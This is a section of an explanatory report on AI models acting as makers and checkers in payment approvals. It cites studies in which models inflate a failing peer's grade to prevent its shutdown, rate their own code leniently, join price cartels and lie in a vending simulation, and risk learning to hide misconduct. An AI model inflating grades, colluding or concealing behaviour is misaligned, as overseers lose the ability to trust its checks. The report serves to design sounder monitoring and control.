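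None of these experiments involved approvals, but the same kind of incentive could arise in an approval system. Suppose a company judges both its maker model and its checker model by how many payments they complete in a day. Every refusal lowers both scores. If the company trains or adjusts the models on those scores, the checker may become more lenient even if the two never communicate. Scoring the checker on whether it catches planted bad payments would remove much of that incentive.

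### Leniency towards a peer

A checker may also go easy on another model even when the checker has nothing to gain. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In some scenarios, a model had to grade another model's work, which the researchers had made bad enough to fail, and a low grade would lead to the other model's shutdown. All eight models sometimes protected the peer, by inflating its grade or disobeying in other ways, and the highest rate was 99%.

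The researchers did not prompt the models to do this. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the models learned about their relationship with the peer from documents they read during the task. The models were more lenient when those documents described a good working relationship, but they also showed leniency when the documents described a bad one.

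*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same effect of past cooperation in most scenarios. The exact rates were less stable, and those for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When the replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low grade, four models protected the human about as much as the AI. Loyalty among machines is therefore an unlikely explanation. The models may be reluctant to give a grade that has drastic consequences for someone, as many human managers are.

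Refusing a payment doesn't usually result in a model being shut down, so this leniency may be much weaker in ordinary approvals. An organization can reduce the risk further by not telling the checker who did the work or what will happen if it fails.

Models can also be lenient towards their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. The models rated the same action in the conversation where they had just taken it and in a new conversation.

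In one test, GPT-5 rated its own code. When it did so in a new conversation, it rated working code above faulty code in 99% of random pairings. This fell to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when they rated it in the original conversation. More reasoning made no consistent difference.

Telling the model that it had written the code had almost no effect when the code appeared in a new conversation. The leniency therefore seems to come from the conversation itself rather than from a preference for code the model is told it wrote. To avoid it, the organization only has to start a new conversation for the check.

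### Rotation, rewards and penalties

Banks rotate staff so that a maker can't count on having a friendly checker. This partly carries over to models, because each check can run in a new conversation, without the shared history that made models lenient in both the peer-preservation and the self-rating experiments.

Rotation also protects a bank because a dishonest clerk risks proposing collusion to an honest colleague. A model checked by a copy of itself faces much less of this risk. If one copy would accept an improper proposal in a given situation, the others probably would too, so rotating among 20 copies adds little protection. Rotating among different models would be closer to what banks do. Price coordination collapsed between unlike algorithms, which is some evidence that this works, though only for one kind of collusion.

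Wynn and colleagues told debating models that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximize it. The models still abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. A promised payoff is a weak substitute for money because the model receives nothing it can use.

Training is a better counterpart, because it does change what a model does in future. According to Will Anderson, Anthropic attributes Claude's cartels and lies in the vending simulation to training on business tasks and on resistance to hostile agents, and it left this training out of Opus 4.8. The change evidently reduced the collusion without ending it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception in that model's runs but reports that it still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did. Anderson therefore overstates the change when he writes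 that the behavior disappeared.

Anderson warns that if bad behavior still earns a high reward in training, penalizing a model whenever a grader catches it may teach the model to hide the behavior. A bank's penalties can teach employees to do the same, but the bank can dismiss one dishonest clerk without changing the rest, whereas training that teaches concealment affects every copy of the model.

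### Whether copies count as separate parties

Two copies of a model have separate conversations and can reach different verdicts, so software will happily record two approvals. Whether they are two parties depends on what might go wrong. The method of listing events that could defeat several approvers together gives a different answer for each kind of failure:

| Possible failure | Does a second copy in a new conversation help? |
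|---|---|
| Leniency towards work done earlier in the same conversation | Yes, in most of Khullar and colleagues' tests |
| A misleading document that only the maker has read | Yes, if the checker doesn't receive it |
| A random slip | Sometimes |
| A false belief from training | Hardly ever |
| A learned tendency, such as putting profit before rules | Hardly ever |

The last two rows are the reason not to count copies as separate parties for any action that could do serious harm. Random errors may also be less common than they seem, since a model can make much the same errors when it repeats a task.

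Copies of the same model have little independence, and they lose some of it when they talk to each other. *The Cost of Consensus* found that copies did better when each corrected its own work than when they debated. Telling a model which family its peers belong to can make this worse. In Soffer and colleagues' experiments, models adopted a wrong answer 16.4% of the time when it came from peers labelled as their own model family, and 6.9% of the time when the peers were labelled as GPT.

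Will Anderson argues that a monitor should always be a different model from the one it watches, ideally from a different family. This is sound advice, but models from different companies also share many mistakes, so a monitor from another family is only partly independent. For a large payment, a company could have a model from another family check the original invoice without seeing the maker's verdict, and keep a person with separate evidence as the second approver.
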